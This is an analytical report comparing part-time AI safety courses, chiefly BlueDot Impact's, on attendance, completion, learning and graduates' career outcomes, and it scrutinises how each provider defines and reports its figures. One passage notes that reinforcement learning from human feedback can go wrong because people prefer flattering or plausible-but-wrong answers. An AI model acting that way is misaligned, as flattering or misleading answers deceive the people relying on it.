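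Participants in both rounds said the main benefit of the project sessions was having to account for their progress. Comments from other participants were less useful, often because nobody else in the group was working on the same subject. This suggests that the weekly goals and familiar groups mattered more than the peer review. BlueDot had already kept people together on its April 2024 governance course, which provides a little evidence on the groups alone. Jones wrote that an initial analysis seemed to show more of them continuing into the project phase, but he gave no numbers.

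But comparing March with June cannot show how much each change contributed, because every June participant had all of them. BlueDot had also rewritten its application questions and was advertising in new places, so the June intake may have included more people who were likely to finish a project whatever help they received. Jones ruled out only one change, feedback from BlueDot on project proposals, which it had tried as an experiment.

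The rise in quality is harder to interpret than the rise in submissions. When more people hand in a project, the extra projects are often weaker, because the most able and motivated people would have finished anyway, but here the average went up. The templates and examples may have helped enough to outweigh that effect, but the judging had also changed. In March, BlueDot used its own staff, some of the facilitators and people it knew as judges. In June, it advertised for judges, tested them on a sample project and had them score submissions against criteria that it had also publicised to participants earlier and more prominently. Some projects may have scored higher because participants knew what the judges wanted, or because the new judges were more generous.

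Under BlueDot's stated standard, a high-quality project had to be new work that was clearly written, directly relevant to AI safety and likely to be useful to other people. In March 2024, 27% of the PhD students on the course met that standard, compared with 6% of postdocs and professors. The gap surprised Jones, who thought PhD students might have the most flexible time. A project of this kind may also be close to what they already do.

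A missing project does not always mean that the participant failed, as the low figure for senior academics illustrates. One person in national security did an interesting-sounding project at work but couldn't share it, so BlueDot could not fully assess it. Others already held senior roles relevant to AI safety in governments or think tanks and prioritised that work. Illness and family emergencies also prevented some people from completing a project. A working professional might have made better use of the 20 hours a project took by spending them on the job that the course was supposed to help with.

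### When a group gets too small

A discussion group designed for eight people does not work well when only three attend. Participants do the activities in pairs, and a group with only three regulars has to cancel or improvise if two are ill. The Centre for Effective Altruism asks facilitators to get in touch when a group has three or fewer people actively attending. BlueDot Impact closed groups with low attendance so that the remaining participants could always talk to people who were engaged.

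In 2024, staff regularly checked past attendance and how many people were expected at upcoming sessions. If a session looked too small, they could add people to it or close the group and move its members elsewhere. Jones found this easier with a large intake, because there were more groups at each time of day and uneven attendance tended to balance out. BlueDot generally aimed for no more than eight or nine people in a taught session, and used smaller groups for projects so that each person had more time with the facilitator.

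When a group was closed, its members could lose both their regular time and the people they had got to know, even though they had often attended more reliably than anyone else. Several participants and facilitators in June 2024 told BlueDot that this was frustrating. In one case staff gave a group and its facilitator little warning and no chance to carry on as they were, which Jones acknowledged was probably a mistake. The problem is worst for people with full-time jobs, who may have chosen the course because it met at the only time they could attend, such as Wednesday evening.

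Closing groups can raise or lower the completion rate. Some people will leave when they have to switch to a different evening, which lowers it. Others will stay because they have moved from a poorly attended group to a more active one. BlueDot's reviews give no separate figures for people whose group closed, so it is unclear which effect is larger.

Merging groups also makes a course look fuller to participants than it is. Suppose 160 people start in 20 groups of eight, and two-thirds are still attending at the end. If BlueDot kept every group open, each would have five or six people left. If it closed some and filled up the rest, it would have about 13 groups of eight, and participants couldn't tell from the size of their own group that 53 people had left.

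Removing inactive people could inflate the rate, depending on how BlueDot counts them. If 100 people start and 67 attend the last taught session, the rate is 67%. If staff have removed ten of the absentees and leave them out of the total, the rate becomes 67 out of 90, or 74%. Jones does not say whether the published percentages include people who withdrew or were removed. The average dropout rate in March 2024 was 17%, so excluding them could noticeably raise the rate.

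### A higher figure, given from memory

In 2024 Jamie Bernardi, the BlueDot co-founder, wrote that close to 80% of participants completed the AI Safety Fundamentals course, though later in the same post he put BlueDot's average at about 75%. When a reader asked what completion meant, he said he had in mind people who attended all eight discussions in the taught part of the course. He added that he was giving the figure from memory and had not checked it, and agreed that completion could be defined in many ways.

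By that definition, the figure is too high for both 2024 rounds. Only 71% to 74% of participants attended the last taught session in the March round, and 67% did in the June round. The share who attended every taught session must have been lower, possibly much lower, since about 70% of the March participants missed at least two sessions over the whole course. Bernardi was more likely remembering attendance at the last session, or a looser measure like the one his colleague Dewi Erwan used for the summer 2021 round. Erwan counted around 120 of the 168 participants (71%) as having attended at least three-quarters of the discussions, which means at least six on a seven-week course.

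Erwan's 71% is close to the figures for 2024, although BlueDot had by then rebuilt the website, the curriculum and the sessions. This similarity is weak evidence about whether those changes affected attendance, because the measures differ and the 2021 participants were early enthusiasts, many of them in their mid-twenties, who had signed up during the pandemic, when they had few other evening plans. Attendance also varied widely among the 2021 groups. Erwan wrote that a few dwindled to nothing while others thrived.

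### Since 2024

No attendance or completion rates were found for BlueDot's 2025 and 2026 courses, whether part-time or intensive. This gap matters because people can apply for these courses now, and the older figures do not carry over to them. AGI Strategy has no project phase, and even the one-page summary of a participant's plan is optional in the September 2026 version.

BlueDot Impact's running totals do not give a reliable completion rate. Dividing the 10,000 alumni it listed in December 2026 by the 12,000 people it had trained gives 83%, but both are round numbers that cover several years and courses, and BlueDot does not say what makes someone an alumnus.

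A shorter course should lose fewer people, but perhaps not many fewer. In March 2024, attendance fell from 93% at the icebreaker to 75% by the sixth taught session, then hardly changed until the projects began. If most dropouts leave early, cutting the later weeks will not keep many of them. BlueDot now also selects more heavily for people who have already taken some action, which could raise attendance, although in March 2024 the strongest applicants attended no better than the rest.

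BlueDot records attendance automatically when people join a call, so it could presumably compare attendance in the part-time and intensive formats easily. Applicants choosing between them would find that useful.

### Compared with other online courses

Most people who start open online courses don't finish them. Jones cites completion rates of 2% to 15% for eight-week courses and 1% to 8% for 12-week courses, and adds that newer studies suggest rates fell between 2012 and 2019. Bernardi used a higher figure of about 20%.

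BlueDot's project figures are fairer to compare with Jones's open-course rates than its attendance figures are. The March course lasted about 12 weeks, including projects, and 36% of participants submitted a project, rising to 50% in June. That is still several times the best rate Jones gives for open courses of the same length.

BlueDot's admissions process must account for some of the gap, since many people who would drop out of an open course never reach BlueDot's first session. The figures don't show how much of the gap this explains.

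Other courses with fixed intakes are a better match, but they publish few comparable numbers. DataTalks.Club's *AI Engineering Buildcamp*, a course on building software with AI models, had 39 people enrolled in its third intake. Fewer than half submitted the first homework, and the course reports a project completion rate of 35.9% and an overall completion rate of 26.4%. These percentages don't quite agree with its counts of 16 project submissions and 11 graduates, and with only 39 people enrolled, a few participants having a busy week could change the result. Still, the project rate is almost the same as BlueDot's March 2024 rate and well below BlueDot's June rate. AI Safety Collab, another part-time programme on AI safety, reports that 63% of its participants completed the course.

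BlueDot's own pandemics course may be the most informative comparison, because it ran in the same format only five months before the March 2024 alignment course. The pandemics course had lower attendance at the last taught session (62%) and fewer projects (25%). Two courses with so much in common can differ by more than ten points, so a difference of that size between BlueDot and another provider would be weak evidence of which one teaches better.

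### What participants learned

BlueDot staff judged what participants gained from the 2024 courses using interviews, conversations with facilitators, written exercises and the projects. They did not test participants before and after the courses. They concluded that the courses did a very good job of building knowledge but only an okay job on motivation and skills.

The most concrete evidence is about what participants learned. BlueDot Impact asked people on the June course to explain reinforcement learning from human feedback about eight weeks after they had studied it. Most got the outline right and understood that the method can go wrong because people tend to prefer answers that flatter them or that look correct but aren't.

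Few participants could describe how people's preferences get into the model. People compare answers to the same prompt, and developers use many of these comparisons to give each answer a score. They then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those scores. Its predictions are used to train the original model, usually with a limit on how far it can move from where it started. Someone who plans to work on policy can probably manage without these details. An engineer who wants to do alignment research will need them, but could look them up in an afternoon.

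These interviews covered only people who had stayed on the course. The exercises were also weaker evidence because website faults lost written answers. Some participants already knew a good deal when they started. One had studied an older version of the curriculum alone and wished they had taken the course with a group from the start.

Jones acknowledged that BlueDot had not been deliberate enough about which skills it was trying to develop. He thought discussions helped somewhat with critical thinking, but not very directly. Writing was slightly better than in March, after BlueDot had introduced the write-up template and given more pointed comments on drafts. Research taste, the ability to tell a promising research idea from a poor one, improved more, and Jones gave much of the credit to the proposal template. Most people, though, only went from "poor" to "okay".

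No one could expect much more from a 20-hour project. A PhD student usually spends years developing the same judgement, with a supervisor who can say early on that an idea won't work, whereas many BlueDot participants had no expert feedback on their proposals. But these skills matter most for getting hired. Jones wrote that many hiring managers had told BlueDot that people trying to enter AI safety lacked them. BlueDot considered admitting only applicants who were already strong in all three, so that it could concentrate on knowledge and motivation, but found that relatively few would qualify.

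## Part-time courses run by other organisations

BlueDot lets anyone run their own version of its courses, so people who don't get a place, or who would rather meet in person than on Zoom, can sometimes take almost the same course elsewhere. Other organisations have written their own material, and their courses differ more. One admits everyone who signs up, another spends 14 Saturdays on programming, and a third covers only Canadian policy.

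### What BlueDot lets other groups copy

Friends, colleagues and student societies can use BlueDot Impact's curricula without asking permission. They may share and change the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents, provided they credit BlueDot, accept the material without warranty, and make clear who is running the course. Many of the readings don't belong to BlueDot, so a group may need the original publisher's permission to translate one.

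BlueDot's branding rules are stricter. A student society may advertise a course "based on" BlueDot's, but it may not announce a round of the BlueDot AGI Strategy course, or call BlueDot a partner without its agreement. It can give out certificates for its own course, but not for BlueDot's, which may matter to a professional whose employer has heard of BlueDot but not of the local group. People who have taken a local version can still apply to BlueDot, though it doesn't guarantee them a place.

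Companies and institutions that want to run a course internally, or have BlueDot run it for them, must email BlueDot first. BlueDot typically refuses these requests, with exceptions for "particularly high-impact opportunities". It also lists workplace groups among those that can start without asking, so a few colleagues who meet after work probably don't need to email, but a training department should.

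BlueDot offers other groups little practical help beyond its documents. It publishes its facilitator training but won't run it for them, and it shares most of its software but doesn't host it or provide technical support. Groups that have talented members and can convincingly explain what their course will achieve can apply for money for a venue, snacks or a stipend.

BlueDot has also worked directly with a few groups, but found that involving a third party could create more work than it saved, especially on a small course. The groups wanted their own facilitators, a room, different readings or a translation, and each change meant more messages whenever someone fell ill or a room was unavailable. BlueDot had also built its software for its own courses, so other organisers found it hard to use only one part. Some of this was probably unavoidable. Groups that were happy with the standard course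 could send their members to BlueDot, so those that asked for help mostly wanted something different.

### Evenings in Montréal

AI Safety Montréal is using two of BlueDot's curricula for free, in-person courses this autumn. The AGI Strategy course meets on Mondays and has 10 to 12 places. The Frontier AI Governance course meets on Tuesdays from 17 November to 22 December and has 12 places. Both meet from 6 to 9 pm. Neither has finished, so there are no completion figures yet.

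The sessions are an hour longer than BlueDot's calls, and the advertised weekly hours don't seem to include the extra hour. AI Safety Montréal estimates five hours a week for AGI Strategy, but the three-hour session and the three hours of preparation that BlueDot plans for add up to six. For the governance course, AI Safety Montréal advertises six to seven hours a week but lists four to five hours at home and three in person, which add up to seven to eight. Participants also have to travel, and someone who goes straight from the office to a Tuesday session might not get home until ten.

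A missed week is also harder to make up. BlueDot participants can usually join another group, but each Montréal course has only one group, so a participant who is away on business on a Monday misses that week's discussion. The organisers ask people to say in advance if they can't come. In return, participants meet the same people every week, all of whom live close enough to see each other after the course ends. The Monday group can also hold its discussions in French if its members prefer, although the readings are in English.

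Admission seems easier than at BlueDot. The organisers read every application and look for people who will do the reading, attend every week and act on what they learn. They don't ask applicants to show that they have already started working on the problem, and they tell people to apply even if they are unsure.

### AI Safety Collab

AI Safety Collab does much of the administration that BlueDot found too costly to do for local groups. It is a project of ENAIS, a European network of people and groups working on AI safety. A central team handles applications and scheduling and trains facilitators, while local organisers advertise the course, look for facilitators and hold optional meetups. ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* that a local organiser's work would take two to ten hours a week before the course and no more than three once it began. In reply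 to a reader's question, ENAIS said it couldn't afford to pay facilitators that round.

The summer 2025 course lasted eight weeks, followed by an optional four-week project. Participants chose between a technical track, which used the AI Safety Atlas textbook, and a governance track, which used BlueDot's curriculum. For the round that began in January 2026, the organisers shortened the course to an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, and everyone used a course from the Atlas. A fixed curriculum probably makes it easier to serve many groups at once, but it gives those groups less of the choice they had wanted from BlueDot.

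When it advertised the summer 2025 round, ENAIS reported a completion rate of 63% and satisfaction of 8.9 out of 10 in earlier rounds. It gave neither the number of participants behind these figures nor a definition of completion. The 63% matches one of two earlier rounds in Germany, for which AIS Collab Germany published the numbers:

| | Winter 2023 | Summer 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 118 | 83 |
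| Attended at least one session | 63 | 60 |
| Completed | 30 | 38 |
| Completed, as a share of those who attended at least once | 48% | 63% |
| Completed, as a share of applicants | 25% | 46% |
| Submitted a project | fewer than 5 | 2 |

The German organisers didn't define completion either, but it can't have required a project and may not have required staying until the end. In summer 2024, weekly attendance fell from about 78% to about 38% by weeks six and seven, then recovered to around 48%. If these are percentages of the 60 people who attended at least once, about 29 were at the last session, nine fewer than completed the course. By comparison, 67% of participants in BlueDot's alignment course that summer attended the last taught session.

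Open admission may explain much of the difference. The German organisers accepted all but one of the 83 applicants in summer 2024, and 22 of those they accepted never came. In the winter round, 55 of the 118 applicants never came. At BlueDot, few people with a confirmed place missed the first meeting. The German course was open to people whom BlueDot might have rejected for having no plan, but those who kept coming could end up in very small groups, with about three of eight members present at 38% attendance.

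The German organisers recommended compulsory exercises, a final project with a small prize, and stricter rules for certificates. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), which supports courses that use the Atlas, already has such rules. To earn its certificate, participants must attend at least 80% of sessions (missing no more than one on an eight-week course), read the textbook, take an active part in discussions, and submit a project or an equivalent contribution. Few of the German participants could have met the last requirement with a project.

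The satisfaction figures are harder to trace. In Germany, the average score for whether people would recommend the course was 7.8 out of 10 in winter, from only 18 responses, and 7 in summer, from only eight. The sense of community scored higher, at 8.9 and 9.1. ENAIS's 8.9 could be the winter community score, but it could also be a real average from other rounds. By November 2026, the page for the organisers' new *Better Futures Fellowship* listed an average recommendation score of 8.97 across 11 rounds, with 2,361 applicants and more than 1,000 participants.

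In December 2025 ENAIS and colleagues reported newer figures of 54% for completion and 9.5 out of 10 for satisfaction, again without defining them. Completion can fall while satisfaction rises if disappointed people leave before the final survey. ENAIS published these figures before the four-week version of the course began, so they don't show whether halving its length kept more people on it.

### The Center for AI Safety and Lens Academy

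The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, built its online course around its own textbook. Its *AI Safety, Ethics and Society Course* has eight taught weeks followed by four weeks on a personal project. The first week is an introduction to machine learning, which experienced participants can skip. The course takes about five hours a week, including a 90-minute video call with a facilitator. It is free, and admission is by application.

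The workload is close to that of BlueDot's 2024 courses, but the subject is wider. Participants study accidents and the risk that people will become too dependent on AI, as well as loss of control and misuse. The course draws on safety engineering, economics and the study of complex systems, so it could suit an engineer or economist who wants to start from a field they already know. The Center for AI Safety has also recruited by profession. In *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals*, Anders Edson invited members of a political science mailing list to apply for the winter 2025 intake.

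To earn a certificate, participants must attend the taught phase and submit some output from their project. The Center for AI Safety says the course has trained more than 1,000 people, but publishes no completion rate. The last intake listed on its course page finished on 1 February 2026, and since then people have only been able to register their interest. They can still take a free, shorter version on Coursera. The center's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* describes this version as an updated abridgement of the textbook in three modules. It covers AI's capabilities, risks and governance.

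Lens Academy, a nonprofit that began testing its first course with 20 students, does not select its students. In *Enrollments Open* (June 2026), it promised that people could sign up in two minutes and nobody would be rejected. The course took about five hours a week for six weeks, with online discussions in small groups. Lens Academy has since added more specialised courses. *Announcing Forecasting, Modeling, and Shaping AI Futures* describes one for people who already work in AI safety or have taken an introductory course, which runs either over six weeks or in five days.

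Lens Academy wants to keep the cost of each extra student below $10, according to its *Superintelligence risk education that scales*. Volunteers lead the discussions, and software does some of the teaching. After a section of reading, an AI tutor asks the student to explain something in their own words and helps them improve the answer. Beginners can also ask the tutor basic questions without holding up the group, which could reduce one of the risks of open admission.

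*Reflections on Lens Academy*, written by a participant in Lens Academy's six-week beginners' course, describes the course's exercises. Before looking back at a chapter, students wrote down everything they could remember, then noted what had confused them or what they doubted, and then answered questions about it. Each student also had another participant as an accountability partner, who checked every week that they had done the reading. The writer found this surprisingly effective. It also takes little time for someone with a job, since sending a message takes a minute. But this is the account of one enthusiastic person who finished, and Lens Academy's announcements don't include a completion rate.

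The participant also liked having a single main text, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because each week's discussion built on earlier chapters. The book argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. A busy reader may find one book easier to follow than dozens of articles, but gets a narrower view of the subject. Lens Academy set out to focus on misaligned superintelligence, which it considers the central risk. Its founder replied to the participant that the academy's other courses use many sources and that this one would probably add more.

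### Courses for people who work in government

Most of these courses teach people about AI in general and leave them to work out what their own government should do. AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS), a volunteer-based group, wrote a course on that question for Canada. It covers the influence of middle powers, the main people and institutions in Canadian AI policy, working for change from inside and outside government, and what Canada has done so far. AIGS recommends BlueDot's governance course as preparation, so a newcomer would need time for both.

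According to the *Canadian AI Policy Course*, the organisers used to select applicants with the strongest potential to produce original policy work. The course is now self-paced, so participants don't need to find a time to meet, but they also have no group or deadlines. AIGS last updated the content in October 2025 and is looking for volunteers to take it over, who would have to keep up with changes in both AI and Canadian politics without BlueDot's funding. There is no completion rate for either version.

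In the United States, Khullani Abdullahi adapted BlueDot's AGI Strategy course for elected officials, their advisers, agency heads and planners in state and local government. *AGI Strategy for Leaders in Government* is listed as five 90-minute Zoom sessions, each with two hours of preparation. The total of 17.5 hours is 30% less than for BlueDot's version. Each session starts at 9 a.m. with a 20-minute briefing, followed by 40 minutes of discussion and 30 minutes in smaller groups. Participants can stay afterwards to network.

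A morning course leaves participants' evenings free. An agency director can probably count it as work, but a junior employee may need a manager's permission to attend. Sessions are off the record, which should make it easier for officials to admit what they don't know.

Abdullahi kept the outline of BlueDot's course but changed much of the content. Participants consider what would happen to local tax revenue if many office workers lost their jobs, how to protect city infrastructure from cyberattacks, and whether agencies and their suppliers should have to follow the risk management framework of NIST, the American standards institute. BlueDot tells people who want to learn about compliance to look elsewhere, but compliance is one of the few parts of AI governance that a city official can act on directly. Participants do have to take more of the general case for worrying about AGI on trust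 when a course spends less time on it. Abdullahi has published no completion or satisfaction figures.

### Saturdays spent programming

Discussion courses can explain interpretability but don't give much practice in it. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the programming in an intensive course of about five weeks, which is impractical for most people with jobs, especially those on another continent. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) spreads part of ARENA's material over 14 Saturdays so that people in the Asia-Pacific region can study it without moving or resigning. Its founder, Yanni Kyriacos, estimated in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)* that flying people in and housing them would cost five to ten times as much.

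TARA first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from March to May 2025. Participants met on Saturdays from 9:30 am to 5 pm for a one-hour lecture and programming in pairs, with help from an online teaching assistant. They studied for another three hours and 25 minutes in an average week, for a total of about 11 hours. The course spent three weeks on the foundations of machine learning, five on language models and interpretability, three on evaluations and three on projects. Each Saturday covered roughly one day of ARENA, and at that pace all of ARENA would have taken 25 weeks. The organisers left out reinforcement learning, which several participants had wanted.

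Mixing skill levels caused problems here too, as some participants felt held back by a mismatch with their partner. The organisers changed the pairs every week so that people would meet each other and learn from different partners. On the course's length, 37% thought 14 weeks was about right, 37% thought it was a little too long and 26% a little too short.

TARA has the highest completion rate of any course here and one of the clearest definitions of completion. According to TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline*, 19 of the 21 people accepted (90%) completed the course, meaning they attended at least ten of the 14 Saturdays and finished a project. The organisers chose the 21 from 46 applicants without interviews. Each paid a bond of A$150, and those who finished got back A$165.

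The 90% is not average weekly attendance, which would have been 65% if the 19 had each attended exactly ten sessions and the other two none. With only 21 participants, the long-run rate for a course like this could plausibly be as low as 70%, though that would still be well above the 50% of participants who submitted a project in BlueDot's best round. TARA's participants had whole Saturdays set aside for their projects, while BlueDot's had to find most of their 20 hours elsewhere in the week.

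TARA's satisfaction figures come from the 19 people who finished, all of whom answered the final survey. On average, they rated their likelihood of recommending the course at 9.43 out of 10. In its advert for 2026, TARA wrote that 94% of participants would recommend the course, which looks like the same average turned into a percentage of people. The two aren't equivalent, since the average could be 9.43 even if everyone would recommend the course. TARA also wrote that 45% of participants were full-time professionals, so most of the first participants were students or had other arrangements. The 90% completion rate may therefore be a poor guide to how many people with full-time jobs would finish.

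TARA's first round cost A$18,880, or A$899 per participant, but the venues were free and the organisers were volunteers or had other funding. *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes* reports that TARA had accepted about 75 people in six cities by early 2026. TARA (2026) considered 12 cities, from Auckland to Delhi, for the second round that year. It reported a 90% likelihood of recommending the course and 95% satisfaction with how it was run, but did not give a new completion rate.

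AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* is scheduled for 14 Saturdays between 21 November 2026 and 6 March 2027, from 9 am to 5 pm, with up to 12 people at a time and free lunch. Applicants need Python and a good grounding in mathematics, and they submit a code sample and have a 30-minute interview. Including three to four hours of study during the week, the full 14 weeks would take more than 150 hours, about six times as long as AGI Strategy.

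Unlike TARA's participants, each person in Montréal agrees an individual plan with the instructor and can start on any Saturday. An experienced programmer can skip the basics and finish sooner. Any completion rate will be harder to interpret because participants will complete different plans. Participants pay a $300 deposit, which they get back when they complete their plan. The organisers waive it for anyone who says it is a barrier, without asking why.

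### Whether deposits and meeting in person help

The courses differ in so many ways that their completion rates say little about any one choice:

| Course | Where people meet | Admission | Main activity | Scope | Hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montréal, evenings | In person | Selective | Discussion | General | 6–8, counting the full session |
| AI Safety Collab | Mostly online | Nearly open in 2024 | Discussion | General | 2–3, plus the session |
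| Center for AI Safety | Online | By application | Discussion and a project | General | 5 |
| Lens Academy | Online | Open | Discussion and an AI tutor | General | 5 |
| AIGS | No meetings | Open | Reading | Canadian policy | Not stated |
| Course for US officials | Online | Officials and their staff | Briefings and discussion | State and local policy | 3.5 |
| TARA | In person | Selective | Programming | General | About 11 |
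| Montréal, Saturdays | In person | Selective | Programming | General | 11–12 |

TARA required a deposit, met in person and admitted people selectively, and nearly everyone finished. The German rounds of AI Safety Collab met mostly online and accepted almost everyone, and about half to two-thirds of those who came at least once finished. This is consistent with deposits and in-person meetings helping, but selective admission could explain the whole difference. So could differences in who applies, since people willing to give up 14 Saturdays for TARA have probably already decided that the subject matters to them.

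TARA's A$150 bond probably wasn't the only thing that kept people going. It comes to about one Australian dollar per hour of the course, which is too little to persuade many software engineers to get up early on a Saturday. The bond may work better at the start, by making people think about whether they can commit before they take a place. An earlier course from the Center for AI Safety instead paid $500 to everyone who completed eight weeks of lectures, homework and discussion. *Skill up in ML for AI safety* describes this as a way to remove financial barriers. This is easier for people on low incomes, but paying 20 graduates would cost $10,000, while a deposit costs the organisers almost nothing.

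A deposit is also harder on some people than on others. A parent whose child falls ill several times can lose both the place and the money, and a student can less easily afford to lose A$150 than a senior engineer can. TARA reduced the risk by allowing four absences, and Montréal's waiver addresses the cost.

The evidence on meeting in person is also weak. TARA's participants estimated their chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 42% on average, and nine of the 19 put it at 30% or lower. They were comparing the whole course with studying alone, so their answers don't separate the effect of meeting in person from that of the deadlines, the partners or the teaching assistant. They had also just finished the course, and may have underestimated what they could have done without help.

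AI Safety Collab is better placed to test whether meeting in person affects attendance. In winter 2023 its German organisers ran two to four in-person groups and about ten online groups. They recorded attendance every week but published only the combined figures. Comparing the two kinds of group would hold the organiser and the admissions process constant, although people who live near a meeting may differ from those who don't. Montréal's results will be less useful for this because every group there meets in person and only the Saturday programme takes a deposit. In a group of 12, one person dropping out also changes the completion rate by about eight percentage points.

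## What course runners report about graduates' careers

BlueDot has published one detailed study of what its graduates went on to do, covering the alignment course that began in January 2022. It has since made two shorter claims about its graduates in general, without explaining how it reached them. No comparable follow-up was found for the other part-time courses, whose organisers mostly report completion and satisfaction.

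### The 2022 intake, two years later

BlueDot Impact staff estimated that 18 of the 342 people they had accepted were already working on AI safety before the course. They based this on applicants' CVs or LinkedIn profiles and on what applicants wrote about their AI safety experience and career plans.

Staff then searched LinkedIn profiles, personal websites and blog posts for signs that each of the 342 was doing work motivated by AI safety. They also sent a survey in January 2024. They concluded that 123 people were now working more or less full-time on AI safety, 105 more than at the start. BlueDot Impact's *Case for support 2024-2026*, a fundraising document, dates the analysis to May 2024.

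BlueDot grouped the 105 by what they had written in their applications. Twenty had expressed no interest in an AI safety career, because they had other plans or none. Staff compared what these 20 had written with what they had done since, read their survey answers, and judged that most would not have been in the field without the course.

The other 85 had already wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. According to BlueDot, they said in a survey that the course had helped them find a good role sooner and do more once in it.

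This is a better method than a survey alone. People who have found the job they wanted are probably more likely to answer a survey, but staff looked for everyone, including those who never replied. The applications also recorded people's plans before the course, so nobody had to remember two years later how interested they had been. Some applicants may have exaggerated their interest to get a place. If so, a few of the 85 belonged with the 20, and BlueDot's estimate of how many people the course brought into the field is too low.

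An online search can easily put people in the wrong category. It will miss a civil servant with no public profile, and it may count someone who blogs about AI safety but does something else for a living. BlueDot doesn't give the survey's response rate or explain how staff decided doubtful cases. The staff were also assessing their own course, and BlueDot cited the result when asking donors for $5 million.

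### Checking the numbers

BlueDot reports that 123 people were 37% of the intake, but 123 out of 342 is 36%. A total of 329 to 336 would give 37%, so staff may have left a few people out of the total or made a mistake.

More importantly, 342 is the number of people offered a place, some of whom may have declined, never attended or stopped after a week. BlueDot's attendance records for 2022 were so patchy that it could hardly have excluded them all. In the summer 2021 round, about 71% attended at least three-quarters of the discussions. If attendance was similar in 2022, about 243 people took most of the course. If all 123 people working in AI safety were among them, their share would be 51%.

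Some of the 123 may also have barely taken the course. BlueDot calls all of them graduates, but an online search would not distinguish someone who attended every discussion from someone who accepted a place, got a job in AI safety the next week and never came to a session.

BlueDot's count of newcomers is correct only if all 18 people who were already in the field at the start were still in it two years later. If three had left, there would have been 108 newcomers. In the body of the study, BlueDot says it believes that "most of the 20" people with no earlier interest would not otherwise have entered the field. That could mean as few as 11, but in the conclusion BlueDot says it of all 20.

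These problems don't change the main conclusion much. A large minority of the people BlueDot accepted in 2022 were working on AI safety two years later, and most of them had wanted to before the course began.

### What the 2022 course cost for each career

At roughly £440 a student, 342 students cost about £150,000. Dividing that by different groups gives very different prices:

| Who is counted | People | Cost per person |
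|---|---|---|
| Everyone who entered the field after the course | 105 | about £1,430 |
| Those who had expressed no interest beforehand | 20 | about £7,500 |
| The fewest people "most of the 20" could mean | 11 | about £13,700 |

The £1,430 figure understates the cost of bringing someone into the field, because it counts 85 people who already meant to enter as people the course brought in. The two higher figures exclude any help the course gave those 85. That help could be worth a lot, but BlueDot doesn't estimate how much sooner they found work. If the course saved them an average of three months each, the field gained about 21 years of work, or 85 years if it saved them a year each.

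The sums also leave out the participants' time. If all 342 people had spent about 25 hours on the course, as in 2021, they would have put in 8,550 hours. At £20 an hour that is worth about £171,000, more than the course itself cost.

Many graduates probably also needed further training, unpaid time or a fellowship before they found a job, and someone had to pay for that. BlueDot doesn't break down the £440, so it is unclear whether that includes the cost of developing the curriculum. The calculations also don't account for how good or useful the graduates' work was.

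Later courses cost more. BlueDot Impact put the cost at £1,200 a student in 2023 and expected it to fall to £550 in 2024. If the 2023 courses had produced the same results as the 2022 one, they would have cost about £3,900 for each additional person in the field and £20,500 for each person who had shown no earlier interest. BlueDot believes its later courses were much better, so the results may have improved too, but it has not published a follow-up that would show this.

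### The claims of 2025 and 2026

In 2025 BlueDot Impact wrote that it had trained about 5,000 people and that around 1,000 of them worked in "high-impact jobs", at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute. It repeated the claim in a job advert, which also set out a plan to place 1,000 people in high-impact roles during 2025, a number that had previously taken three years. No later figure was found showing whether BlueDot met this target.

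In November 2026, BlueDot Impact had a different claim on its home page: "25% of our graduates land impactful roles within six months of completing a course." In *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist who audited 17 programmes noted that BlueDot does not define an impactful role or give a denominator or method. The figure of 1,000 high-impact jobs also lacks a definition, a denominator and a method.

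It is tempting to put the three results in a row, as 36%, 20% and 25%, and conclude that BlueDot's graduates did worse for a while and then recovered. But the figures measure different things:

| | 2022 intake | 2025 claim | 2026 claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| People covered | Everyone offered a place on one alignment course | Everyone trained since 2022, including in biosecurity | "Graduates", not defined |
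| What counts | Roughly full-time work on AI safety | A "high-impact job" | An "impactful role" |
| When | About two years after the course | At the time of writing, however recent the course | Within six months of finishing |
| People already in such work | Identified separately | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Graduates had different amounts of time to change careers, which alone could explain much of the difference. Nearly three-quarters of the people BlueDot had trained by the end of 2024 took a course that year, so most of its graduates had much less time before its 2025 claim than the 2022 intake had before staff looked them up. Their share could still reach 36% later.

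The figures also differ in how they treat people who already worked in the field. An Anthropic engineer who took a course in 2024 and returned to the same job might well count as a graduate in a high-impact job. This is plausible, because BlueDot told donors in 2024 that it had trained technical staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the 2022 intake, 18 of the 123 people working on AI safety (15%) had been doing so before the course. The 2026 claim is better in this respect, since "land" suggests a new role.

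The 25% figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the field. A quarter of BlueDot's 10,000 alumni would be 2,500 people. In October 2026, BlueDot quoted its chief executive, Dewi Erwan, as saying that two to three thousand people work full-time on making AI go well. Many of them never took a BlueDot course, so the 25% can't be the share of all alumni who do this work full-time. It may cover only some courses or only people who answered a survey. BlueDot may also count biosecurity jobs, short fellowships, or policy jobs in which AI is only part of the work.

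BlueDot Impact's other statements are just as hard to compare. Its report on 2023 contained testimonials but no placement figure. In a profile for jobseekers, BlueDot says that "hundreds" of its graduates work at Anthropic, DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute, but it does not say what they do there. After its first bootcamp for operations staff, BlueDot planned to judge success partly by whether graduates were working in AI safety about three months later. Nine participants had said they would apply for jobs in the field.

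BlueDot could get real trend data by repeating the 2022 study for the alignment courses of March and June 2024. More than two years have passed since those courses, and BlueDot has reliable attendance records for them. It could compare the result with the 36% with little adjustment, and could also report it separately for people who finished the course.

### Money and advice after the course

Since 2022 BlueDot has also added a good deal of support around its courses, which makes it harder to tell what the courses themselves contribute. In 2024 it was already introducing its best students to experts and sharing data about participants with organisations that were hiring. These included Anthropic, the research centre Constellation and GovAI, which studies AI governance. It now offers one-to-one advice and several kinds of grant as well:

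| Grant | Awarded | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
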